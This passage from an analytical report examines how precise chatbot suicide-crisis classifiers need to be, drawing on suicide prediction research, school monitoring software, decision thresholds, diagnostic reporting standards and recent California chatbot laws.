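Anthropic's feedback conversations probably differ from random traffic in both ways. A random sample from users who agreed in advance to research, as in the Ash audit, would be closer to ordinary traffic. Seventy flagged conversations from such users would be better evidence about the 0.076% figure than the 350 ratings are.

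## How much precision is enough: suicide prediction and school monitoring

Whether a classifier is precise enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does and what a correct flag achieves. Psychiatrists have argued about this for decades because many have tried to predict which patients will die by suicide, and nearly all the patients they flag do not. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, described this problem and pointed out that it applies to any infrequent event.

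### Predicting suicide from health records

Alex Pokorny followed 4,800 men admitted to a veterans' hospital in Houston and rated 803 of them high-risk. According to *Pokorny's complaint*, 30 of the 803 died by suicide in the next five years, as did 37 of the other 3,997. The ratings therefore had a sensitivity of 45% but a precision of 3.7%. Pokorny found that many false alarms unacceptable, though he could have accepted a test that missed half of the suicides.

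Larger datasets and newer methods have not removed the problem. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but their precision for suicide deaths was 1% or less. Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

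The US Veterans Health Administration already uses such a model. Every month, its REACH VET program estimates each patient's risk of suicide in the next 30 days and flags the top 0.1%. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. The table shows the monthly averages.

| Outcome within 30 days | Among all 6.28 million patients | Among the 6,276 flagged | Precision | Sensitivity |
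|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide death | 179 | 3.4 | 0.054% | 1.9% |
| Suicide attempt or death | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 14.5% |

The same flags are almost 100 times as precise when attempts count as well as deaths. Even a perfect model could not exceed 2.9% precision for deaths, because the program flags about 6,300 people a month and only about 180 patients die by suicide.

A successful program can also make its model look less precise, because when a clinician prevents a suicide, the correct flag is counted as a false alarm. Harris and colleagues think this effect was small in their data.

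### The case for tolerating low precision

*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler et al., 2020) argues that a prediction model with low precision can still be useful. It compares using such a model to prescribing statins to adults with mildly raised cholesterol. Only about 0.75% of these adults would develop cardiovascular disease in a given year, and preventing one case takes nearly 500 person-years of treatment. Health systems still consider the treatment cost-effective because the drug is cheap and the disease is serious.

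In their own model of veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals, 1.2% of the highest-risk 5% of discharges were followed by suicide within a year, a higher precision than in the statin example. They also point out that clinicians' unaided judgment, the usual alternative, predicts suicide no better than a model does.

However, this argument holds only if the intervention works, and Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the intensive follow-up they have in mind would prevent suicides. An earlier review by Kessler's group, *Suicide prediction models* (2019), concluded that existing tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good.

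In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) calculated how precise a model would have to be to make each of two actions cost-effective. They counted an action as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

| Action after a flag | Cost per patient | Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | Precision needed for attempts | Precision needed for deaths |
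|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These requirements are low, but so is the expected effect. With a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%, the follow-up calls would prevent about 3% of suicide deaths in the population. The calculation also treats lost money and time as the only harms of false alarms, so it would not apply to an action that frightens people or takes away their freedom. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* likewise rules out involuntary psychiatric holds based on a low-precision model but allows low-risk interventions.

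When REACH VET flags a patient, a coordinator tells the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tested whether this helps by comparing flagged patients with those just below the cutoff, before and after the program began. The program was associated with more new safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and a drop of five percentage points in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt (two points without adjustment for age and sex). They found no effect on deaths within six months.

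Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and again found no effect on suicide deaths. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. They would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

In McCarthy and colleagues' study, 0.28% of the flagged veterans died by suicide within six months. That exceeds the precision that Ross and colleagues require for either action. It remains uncertain whether the program prevents deaths, and making the model more precise would not resolve that.

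### Predicting a death and detecting a message

A precision of 1% means something different for a chat crisis classifier than for REACH VET. REACH VET predicts a future event, so nobody can tell whether a flag was right until the 30 days have passed. The crisis classifier detects what someone is writing now, so a clinician can usually check a flag by reading the conversation.

Low precision is easier to defend in a suicide prediction model than in a chat classifier, because many people whom the prediction model wrongly flags are unwell and could use help. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* found that Norwegian adolescents whom a model had wrongly flagged were three to seven times as likely to make a first suicide attempt later as those it had correctly cleared. A novelist whom a chat classifier flags for a scene about suicide may need no help.

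A classifier that detected every suicidal message without error would still predict death poorly. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts. Outside psychiatric care, 0.3% of those who had expressed them later died by suicide. Across all settings, about 60% of those who died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them.

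Suicide is harder to predict over shorter periods. In a model of patients who have recently left a psychiatric hospital, *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) estimates about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, and at least 4,600 over a single day. A provider deciding whether to call an ambulance has to judge the risk over the next few hours.

### Software that scans students' writing

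Thousands of US school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. The task is detection, as it is for a chatbot's safety classifier, but the alerts go to adults with power over the student.

The companies do not publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from schools that keep their own records. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) reports that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

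A precision of about one-third is far higher than REACH VET's, although the alerts covered nudity and violence as well as self-harm. But Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before sending it to schools. Lawrence students allege in a lawsuit that contractors do this work, according to the AI Incident Database. If staff did check these alerts, the schools still considered most of the ones they received nonissues. Human review does not guarantee high precision, especially if the reviewers do not know the student or the assignment.

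How often the software flags students also depends on what they write. In the school district of Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged about 10% of students within a year, but about one in four at the district's arts school, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. Creative writing may explain part of the difference. The arts school called in one student over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

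For some students, an alert led only to a conversation. A counselor in the Vancouver district said that even a false alarm let her meet a student she might not have met otherwise. But Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts to the school safety program in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations over four years. She does not report how many of those students were in danger. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told her that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

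In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. According to her parents, the police strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the software was intended to find early warning signs before they became a police matter, and that the school had not used it that way.

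The company largely decides what to flag, while the school or the law decides what happens next. This division is a problem because a low threshold may be reasonable if a counselor follows up, but not if the police do.

Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They changed its settings to reduce false alarms. After the launch, the superintendent said staff had been unprepared and overwhelmed (Lawrence Journal-World, *New security system that monitors students’ computer use*). None of these accounts includes the number of students in danger that the software missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

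### The decision threshold

A simple rule connects precision with consequences. Let *p* be the probability that a particular flag is a true case, *B* the benefit of acting on a true case compared with doing nothing, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting does more good than harm, on average, if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

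The rule already includes the harm of missing a case, which is the loss of the benefit *B*. The more harmful a miss is, the lower the threshold.

The table applies the rule to four actions. The costs are invented for illustration, and the unit is the cost of one unneeded banner.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit of a correct flag | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 100 | 1% |
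| Human review | 20 | 400 | 4.8% |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| Call to an emergency service | 20,000 | 5,000 | 80% |

Unlike a banner, human review takes staff time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. An unneeded alert can damage a family relationship or reveal a secret. An unneeded police visit can end in violence or a forced hospital stay.

The benefit of an emergency call is low in the table because it is an average. Some people who write about suicide are in immediate danger, and a call might save them. Most are not, and a police visit could harm them even when the classifier is right about their suicidal thoughts. If the average benefit were zero or negative, no level of precision would justify calling automatically. The provider would first need evidence of immediate danger.

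The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, which varies between people. If the harm from an unneeded alert were 3,000 instead of 1,000, perhaps because a teenager's parents are likely to punish them, the threshold would rise from 25% to 50%. An adult who has chosen a trusted contact is probably harmed less by a false alarm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) similarly suggest in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that a doctor might require a higher predicted risk before admitting a patient who has plenty of support at home.

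The rule applies to each flag, whereas precision is an average over all flags. Suppose a classifier raises 1,000 flags, of which 500 have high scores and are right 60% of the time, and 500 have low scores and are right 5% of the time. If the threshold for alerts is 25%, the provider should send alerts only for the high-scoring flags, even though overall precision is 32.5%. To do this, it needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 25% of the flags with a score of 0.25 are true cases.

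### Net benefit

Kessler and colleagues recommend judging a tool by its net benefit, which combines correct flags and false alarms in one number:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × *C* / *B*

Researchers usually divide this by the number of people or items. A result of zero is no better than never acting.

The next table uses two systems from the earlier calculations for a million messages, 500 of them suicidal. The single classifier finds 475 cases and raises 9,995 false alarms. Adding the best second stage leaves 428 detected cases and 500 false alarms.

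| Action | Net benefit, single classifier | Net benefit, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 375 | 423 |
| Human review | −25 | 403 |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | −2,857 | 261 |
| Call to an emergency service | −39,505 | −1,572 |

If errors are weighted this way, the single classifier is good enough for showing a banner, does about as much good as harm when it sends cases to human review, and does far more harm than good when it triggers alerts. Two stages are enough for alerting a parent, but not for making an emergency call.

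The second stage removes 9,495 false alarms but loses 47 true cases, which is about 200 false alarms removed for each case lost. Using it to decide who sees the banner is therefore better only if one missed case is less serious than about 200 unneeded banners. A provider that considers a missed case worse than that should show the banner after the first stage and use the second stage only for more intrusive actions.

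Using a different threshold for each action also reduces the harm from missed cases, because someone whose messages fall short of the threshold for an alert can still see a banner. But people may still treat the absence of a flag as a sign of safety. Critics of suicide prediction worry that clinicians will deny treatment to patients whom a model rates as low-risk, and a chatbot that treated unflagged users as safe could likewise fail to help some who need it.

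### What chatbot providers do

Crisis banners appear automatically. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, compared the public policies of six AI companies as of February 2026. Most provided crisis resources, but Meta let developers using its Llama models decide whether to turn on banners and blocking, and DeepSeek had no public policy on self-harm.

Some automatic responses disrupt the user more than a banner does. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-probability cases to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Under such a policy, a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that even when the flag is right, cutting off the conversation may abandon someone in a crisis.

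OpenAI staff review alerts to parents and trusted contacts before sending them. In August 2025, OpenAI said that the team reviewing threats to others could also ban accounts. OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that contacted the police about a user's risk of suicide or self-harm.

This order broadly fits the decision rule, since more intrusive actions require more checking. But OpenAI has not published the precision of its alerts before or after review, or the probability it requires before sending one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds are reasonable. OpenAI aims to complete reviews for trusted contact alerts in under an hour, but that may be too slow to help someone in immediate danger, which reduces the benefit of a correct alert.

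### When false alarms make correct flags less useful

The calculations above assume that every false alarm does the same harm and doesn't affect how people respond to later flags. But people may stop paying attention after many false alarms. Seyedsalehi and Fazel warn of this "alarm fatigue" among clinicians, and it may also affect reviewers and parents. The clinicians in the Ash audit could not keep up even with the flags from a research sample.

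Users may also learn to ignore banners after repeated false alarms. If that halved the chance that someone in a crisis would use the helpline, the benefit of a correct banner would fall from 100 to 50 and the precision threshold would double to about 2%. Some of the novelists and nurses who see the most unneeded banners may later need help themselves.

More intrusive actions can change what people write. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalization, and that some avoid helplines for the same reason. If users expect a chatbot to alert their parents or the police, some may stop mentioning suicide or refer to it only in coded language. The classifier would then miss more cases, and the people it missed would not even see a banner.

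## Which reporting standards would fit

Outsiders can judge a provider's thresholds only if the provider publishes its classifier's accuracy and how it was measured. Medical researchers use standard checklists to report this information. A checklist makes omissions easier to notice, but it doesn't ensure that a study is sound or set a minimum accuracy.

### Five guidelines and their current versions

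STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, lists what an accuracy study should report. The current edition dates from 2015, and Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2025) provide a form for it in *The STARD reporting checklist*. The protocol for an AI version, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, reported that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published the completed version, STARD-AI, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

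Reviewers use QUADAS to judge the risk of bias in accuracy studies. QUADAS-3 succeeded QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using the new version first describe an ideal accuracy trial for their question, then assess four areas: the participants, the index test (the test under evaluation), the target condition and the analysis. *Quadas-3* (2026) also has them judge each estimate separately instead of the study as a whole.

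Both changes suit chat classifiers. In an ideal trial of a crisis classifier, clinicians would read a large random sample of the product's conversations without knowing which ones the classifier had flagged. One study can also contain estimates of very different quality. For example, the random sample in the Ash audit gave a much firmer estimate of the judge's specificity than of its sensitivity.

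The TRIPOD guidelines cover prediction models, such as the one REACH VET uses. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* replaces the 2015 edition. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* covers studies that develop or evaluate language models for healthcare. It is a "living guideline", meaning its maintainers keep revising it. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), published in 2025, covers studies of the health advice that chatbots give.

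STARD-AI is the closest fit for a safety classifier because it gives a yes-or-no answer that evaluators can compare with a reference standard. CHART suits tests of a chatbot's replies, and TRIPOD-LLM is useful for describing a classifier that is itself a prompted language model.

### The STARD-AI items that matter most

The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist has 40 items. Item 3 covers the test's intended use and its place in the workflow. For a crisis classifier, this should include what a flag triggers, since a precision of 10% may be good enough to show a banner but not to alert a parent.

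Items 7 to 10 cover eligibility and sampling, including whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series. Item 11 covers whether the data were collected routinely, collected for the study or taken from an open-source repository. None of these categories describes messages written by a language model, so a developer who used such messages should say so.

Under item 15c, researchers should report the cut-off, the reason for it, and whether they fixed it in advance. If they choose the cut-off that works best on the test data, the measured accuracy will usually be too high. Items 16 and 17 cover the reference standard and blinding. Under item 17b, the Ash team would have to disclose that the judge's prompt described the classifier's result.

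A flow diagram (item 24) shows how many participants reached each stage of a study. For a chat classifier, it would give the number of conversations the system flagged and the number that clinicians read in each group. A diagram for the Ash audit would clearly show the 456 catches that nobody checked.

Three items address spectrum bias directly. Item 26a covers how severe the condition was in those who had it, item 26b covers which other diagnoses the rest had, and item 28 covers whether the data match what one would expect in the intended population. A chat developer could report how many crises were explicit and how many non-cases were fiction, grief or hyperbole. To describe severity, Saltz and Leibowicz point to the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives clinicians common terms for suicide risk.

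Under items 30 and 31, a study should report the full two-by-two table and confidence intervals. Readers can use the table to calculate precision at any prevalence, which they cannot do with the agreement percentages that Anthropic published for its validation set.

Authors can fill in the form and still leave items blank. One research team completed a copy for its own study but left item 22, the intended sample size, empty.

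### What chat needs in addition

STARD-AI distinguishes between participants and data, but it does not require studies to report the rule for combining many results into one. A report on a chat classifier has to state whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a person, and how many flagged messages it takes to flag a person.

Long conversations add the problem of timing. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move toward a crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. If a user first mentions a plan in message 20 and the classifier flags it at message 200, the result is still a true positive when whole conversations are scored. Under item 27, researchers report the interval between the index test and the reference standard. For chat, the interval between the first sign of a crisis and the flag is more useful.

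Role-play does not fit under "alternative diagnoses" either. Because developers differ on whether a classifier should flag it, the report needs an explicit rule.

Medical tests also change more slowly than chatbots. Under item 13, a report gives the software version, and under item 15a, enough detail to replicate the test, which for a prompted model includes the prompt. But a provider can change a prompt in an afternoon. Replacing the chatbot can also affect the accuracy of an unchanged classifier, because users may write differently to a chatbot that answers differently. A report should list the changes that would make its figures out of date.

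Item 12 covers the experience and background of the people who labeled the data. If an LLM judge did the labeling, readers need its version, prompt and threshold, and its sensitivity and specificity against human labels. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 health studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen studies used no human experts to validate the judge, 36 did not test it for bias, and none tested whether its verdicts stayed stable over time. Li and colleagues also warn that when the judge and the system under test have the same gaps in knowledge, high agreement may only reflect those gaps. A provider that builds both from one model family should report that it did so.

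Privacy limits whose conversations can be sampled. If clinicians read only the conversations of users who agreed to research, the report should give the share of users who agreed. The provider can also compare the classifier's flag rate in this group with the rate among all users, without anyone reading the conversations. A large difference would suggest that the sample is unrepresentative, although similar rates would not prove that it is representative.

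### An LLM judge evaluated as a diagnostic test

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) applied the principles of STARD-AI and related guidelines to an LLM judge. The judge looked for medical answers that were confident despite insufficient evidence. Four language models answered the same 300 questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that told them to check whether they had enough information. The share of answers the judge rated unsafe fell from 49.3% to 24.7% with the second prompt. With a second judge, from another developer, it fell by only 13.1 percentage points.

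Three physicians then rated samples of the answers without knowing the model, the prompt or either judge's verdict. Afrasyab had used the judge's labels to choose the first two samples, which contained too few unsafe answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Afrasyab chose a third sample of 72 answers without looking at any judge's labels, drawing on the kinds of question and prompt most likely to produce unsafe answers. This avoids verification bias while providing enough unsafe answers.

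The judge had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55% against the physicians' ratings. Afrasyab concludes that such a judge is useful for screening and for comparisons, but does not measure the true rate of unsafe answers. The figures support this more strongly than Afrasyab claims. A judge with 55% specificity would flag at least 45% of any set of answers, even if all were safe. This judge flagged only 24.7% of the answers to the second prompt, so its specificity on those must have been at least 75%.

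The samples that physicians reviewed probably contained more borderline answers than the full set, which would be spectrum bias in the validation of the judge. Using the 55% figure to correct both results with the Rogan and Gladen formula would lower the first from 49.3% to about 8% and make the second negative.

### Weighting benchmark failures by prevalence

Safety engineering offers an alternative to the medical checklists. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. One of their proposals is to weight each failure rate by how common the request is in real use:

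calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat. Two of their four results do not follow from the formula. The table converts all four results to the number of requests per 100,000 that the model would answer.

| Request | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat requests | Published result | Result of the formula |
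|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The published version shows violence as almost ten times as large a problem as sexual content, but the formula gives sexual content as about six times as large a problem as violence. The main point still holds after the correction, because refusal rates that all look high can correspond to very different numbers of answered requests.

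For a crisis classifier, the equivalent is (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence, the share of all items that are missed crises. This is worth reporting, but it assumes that real cases are as easy to detect as those in the test, and it leaves out false alarms. It also makes rare harms look unimportant unless evaluators weight them by severity. Self-harm comes last in the table, though a single bad answer there may lead to a death. Yu and colleagues recommend combining likelihood with severity for this reason.

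### A one-page accuracy report

The template below combines the main STARD-AI items with the additions for chat. The classifier and all of its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Helpline banner for adults. Not for alerts to relatives or emergency calls |
| Definition of a case | The user expresses current suicidal thoughts or an urge to self-harm, directly or indirectly |
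| Fiction and role-play | Non-cases, unless the clinician thinks that users are also writing about themselves |
| Unit | One conversation, flagged if any message exceeds the threshold |
| Versions | Classifier 3.2, prompt of August 20, 2026, chatbot model 7. New test due after a change to any of these |
| Threshold | Fixed on September 1, 2026, using separate data |
| Source and sampling | 1,000,000 random English conversations from October 2026. Only users who agreed to research (8% of all users) |
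| Reference standard | One clinician reads each conversation in full. A second reads all suspected crises and a random tenth of the rest (kappa 0.75) |
| Blinding | Clinicians do not see the output of the classifier or the LLM judge |
| Flagged conversations checked | 400 of 1,200, with 160 crises |
| Unflagged conversations checked | 1,000 of the 4,000 that an LLM judge flagged, with 30 crises. 20,000 of the other 994,800, with 1 crisis |
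| Unclear cases | 9 flagged conversations, counted as non-cases |
| Estimated two-by-two table | 480 true positives, 720 false positives, 170 false negatives, 998,630 true negatives |
| Prevalence | 0.065% (95% confidence interval 0.06% to 0.09%) |
| Sensitivity | 74% (54% to 82%) |
| Specificity | 99.93% (99.92% to 99.93%) |
| Precision | 40% (35% to 45%) |
| Precision at other prevalences | 9% at 0.01%, 34% at 0.05%, 61% at 0.15%, 91% at 1% |
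| Sensitivity by type of case | Plan or intent 95%, explicit thoughts without a plan 89%, indirect signs 41% |
| False alarms by type | Of 240: fiction or role-play 96, past thoughts 60, concern for someone else 48, other 36 |
| Delay | Median of 3 user messages between the first sign and the flag |
| Main limits | English only. Clinicians saw no earlier conversations |

The estimated counts are weighted, as in the stratified designs described earlier. Each conversation that a clinician read counts as three if the classifier flagged it, four if only the judge did, and about 50 otherwise. The judge only helps select conversations, and clinicians decide which are crises, so a poor judge makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

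One of the 20,000 conversations that neither system flagged was a crisis. This one case lowers the estimated sensitivity from 80% to 74% and accounts for most of the uncertainty in that estimate.

A company that wants to use the classifier in a different product can use the row on other prevalences to estimate how it would perform there, but the result also depends on the mix of conversations. In a mental health app where 1% of conversations are crises, precision would likely be lower than 91%, because many of the non-crisis conversations would be about past suicidal thoughts or severe distress.

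The breakdown by type of case is more informative than the overall sensitivity. A provider could reasonably say that this classifier detects most users who state a plan, but not that a user who sees no banner is safe, because the classifier misses more than half of those who express themselves indirectly.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems with humanlike responses that can meet a user's social needs. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol.

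From July 1, 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. The report contains the number of crisis referral notifications in the previous calendar year, the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and the protocols for keeping the chatbot from replying about suicidal thoughts or actions in ways the law prohibits. It must include "only the information listed". An operator could describe its validation as part of the protocol, or publish accuracy figures elsewhere, but the law does not require either.

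The number of referrals is the sum of true and false positives. Readers cannot tell from it how many there are of each, or how many crises the system missed. The table shows three invented operators that each have a million conversations and report 1,000 referrals.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Crises that led to a referral | 450 | 50 | 900 |
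| Referrals for non-cases | 550 | 950 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Precision | 45% | 5% | 90% |

The reports would not even include the total of a million conversations, because the law does not require a denominator. A higher count next year could mean more users, more crises, a lower threshold or more banners per conversation.

Operators also give referrals for different reasons. Anthropic's public protocol says the banner can appear when a user is discussing fiction about suicide or asking how to help someone else. These referrals are intentional, but they make the referral count unsuitable for estimating how many users are in crisis. The protocol says Anthropic regularly evaluates its detection systems but gives no accuracy figures.

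One phrase in the law could support a stronger requirement. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", though Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) says the data will help the department understand the scope of suicide-related issues on these platforms, but counts alone cannot do that. The department could ask operators to support their methods with a two-by-two table from their own traffic.

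A California Legislature analysis says an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report each year how often they had detected suicidal thoughts, and to undergo regular third-party audits. The enacted law requires neither. A count of detections would have had the same weakness as a count of referrals, but an auditor could at least have checked some of the conversations behind it.

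### Newer duties to alert and to pause

In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, the operator must alert the parents, according to Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Operators that fail to act may face legal liability. They must also determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

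This law brings back independent audits, but they concern compliance. In a mid-2026 version summarized by CalMatters, the auditor describes whether the operator has set up policies to comply with the law and followed them. An operator could do both with a classifier that misses most threats. The same version requires a risk assessment with a summary of any evaluations of each harm, and sensitivity and precision would fit naturally there. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the audit reports are confidential, and the attorney general will publish an annual report on them starting in 2028.

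A duty to alert parents only about threats the system detects can also give operators an incentive to use a less sensitive system, since fewer alerts mean less work. Liability for missed threats could instead lead operators to set a very low threshold and send many unneeded alerts. Regulators would need both the false negative and false positive rates to notice either problem.

The April 2026 version of another California bill, AB 1988, would require a chatbot to give a warning after a user's first "credible crisis expression", according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to pause the conversation until a human moderator had reviewed the case. If specificity is 99.9% per message, as in the earlier calculation, about 9.5% of users who are well and send 100 messages within 72 hours would get a false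 warning, and about 0.5% would lose access until a moderator had reviewed their case.

The bill would also require operators to document every expression they detect, every pause and every action they take in response. Because a moderator must review each pause, operators could calculate what share of the pauses were justified. That share would measure precision, but only for people the system had flagged twice. The bill does not require anyone to read unflagged conversations, so sensitivity would remain unknown.

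New York's law on AI companions, as enacted in 2025, similarly requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It sets no standard for how accurate the detection must be.

### Cost, privacy and exposure

The template requires clinicians to read many conversations. At two minutes each, the invented study would take them about 800 hours, including second readings. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could pay for that, but a small developer could not. A small developer could still have a clinician read 400 flagged conversations in about 13 hours, report the precision, and state that sensitivity is unknown. This would be more informative than reporting a sensitivity of 99% on generated messages.

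The privacy objection is harder to answer. Clinicians in the example read 21,000 unflagged conversations to find 31 crises, so almost none of the people whose conversations they read were in crisis. Asking for consent makes this more acceptable but the sample less representative. Providers can also remove names before the review and publish only totals. Saltz and Leibowicz list how to protect privacy in reporting as a question the industry has not agreed on.

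The template requires the threshold's error rates and the date on which the developer fixed it, but not its numerical value. Providers may also fear that publishing the value would help people avoid detection, such as a teenager who does not want their parents alerted. The date and error rates give a user little help in wording a message. Examples of missed messages would be more useful for evasion, and a provider could show those only to an auditor.

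Legal exposure probably discourages publication more than the risk of evasion does. A provider that reports a sensitivity of 74% has admitted in writing that it misses about a quarter of crises, and SB 243 already lets injured users sue over violations. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that legal sensitivity and competition limit what AI companies share with one another. If publication is voluntary, the company that measures its misses most carefully may look worst. A common reporting duty would reduce this disadvantage. The confidential audits under SB 1119 could also include the full table, and the attorney general could publish totals across operators.

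### How well the medical model fits

No test can confirm a suicidal crisis the way a biopsy can confirm cancer. Suicide risk is a matter of degree and can change within an hour. A yes-or-no table therefore hides differences between users, and its vocabulary may lead a provider to treat a flag as a diagnosis. AB 1988 would explicitly forbid operators from giving users a diagnosis or an assessment of their risk.

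These are good reasons to report results by severity and to publish how often clinicians disagreed, but weaker reasons to abandon the table. A provider that shows a banner to only some users has made a yes-or-no decision, which can produce false positives and false negatives whether or not suicide risk resembles a disease. Psychiatrists have the same difficulty with their reference standards and still evaluate their screening questions with the same kind of table.

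STARD-AI fits less well for delusion reinforcement and dependency, which clinicians often cannot establish from a transcript. A complete STARD-AI report could give precise accuracy figures that measure only agreement with an unreliable label. For these two targets, a developer should name the narrow behavior that annotators labeled, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and report accuracy for that behavior.
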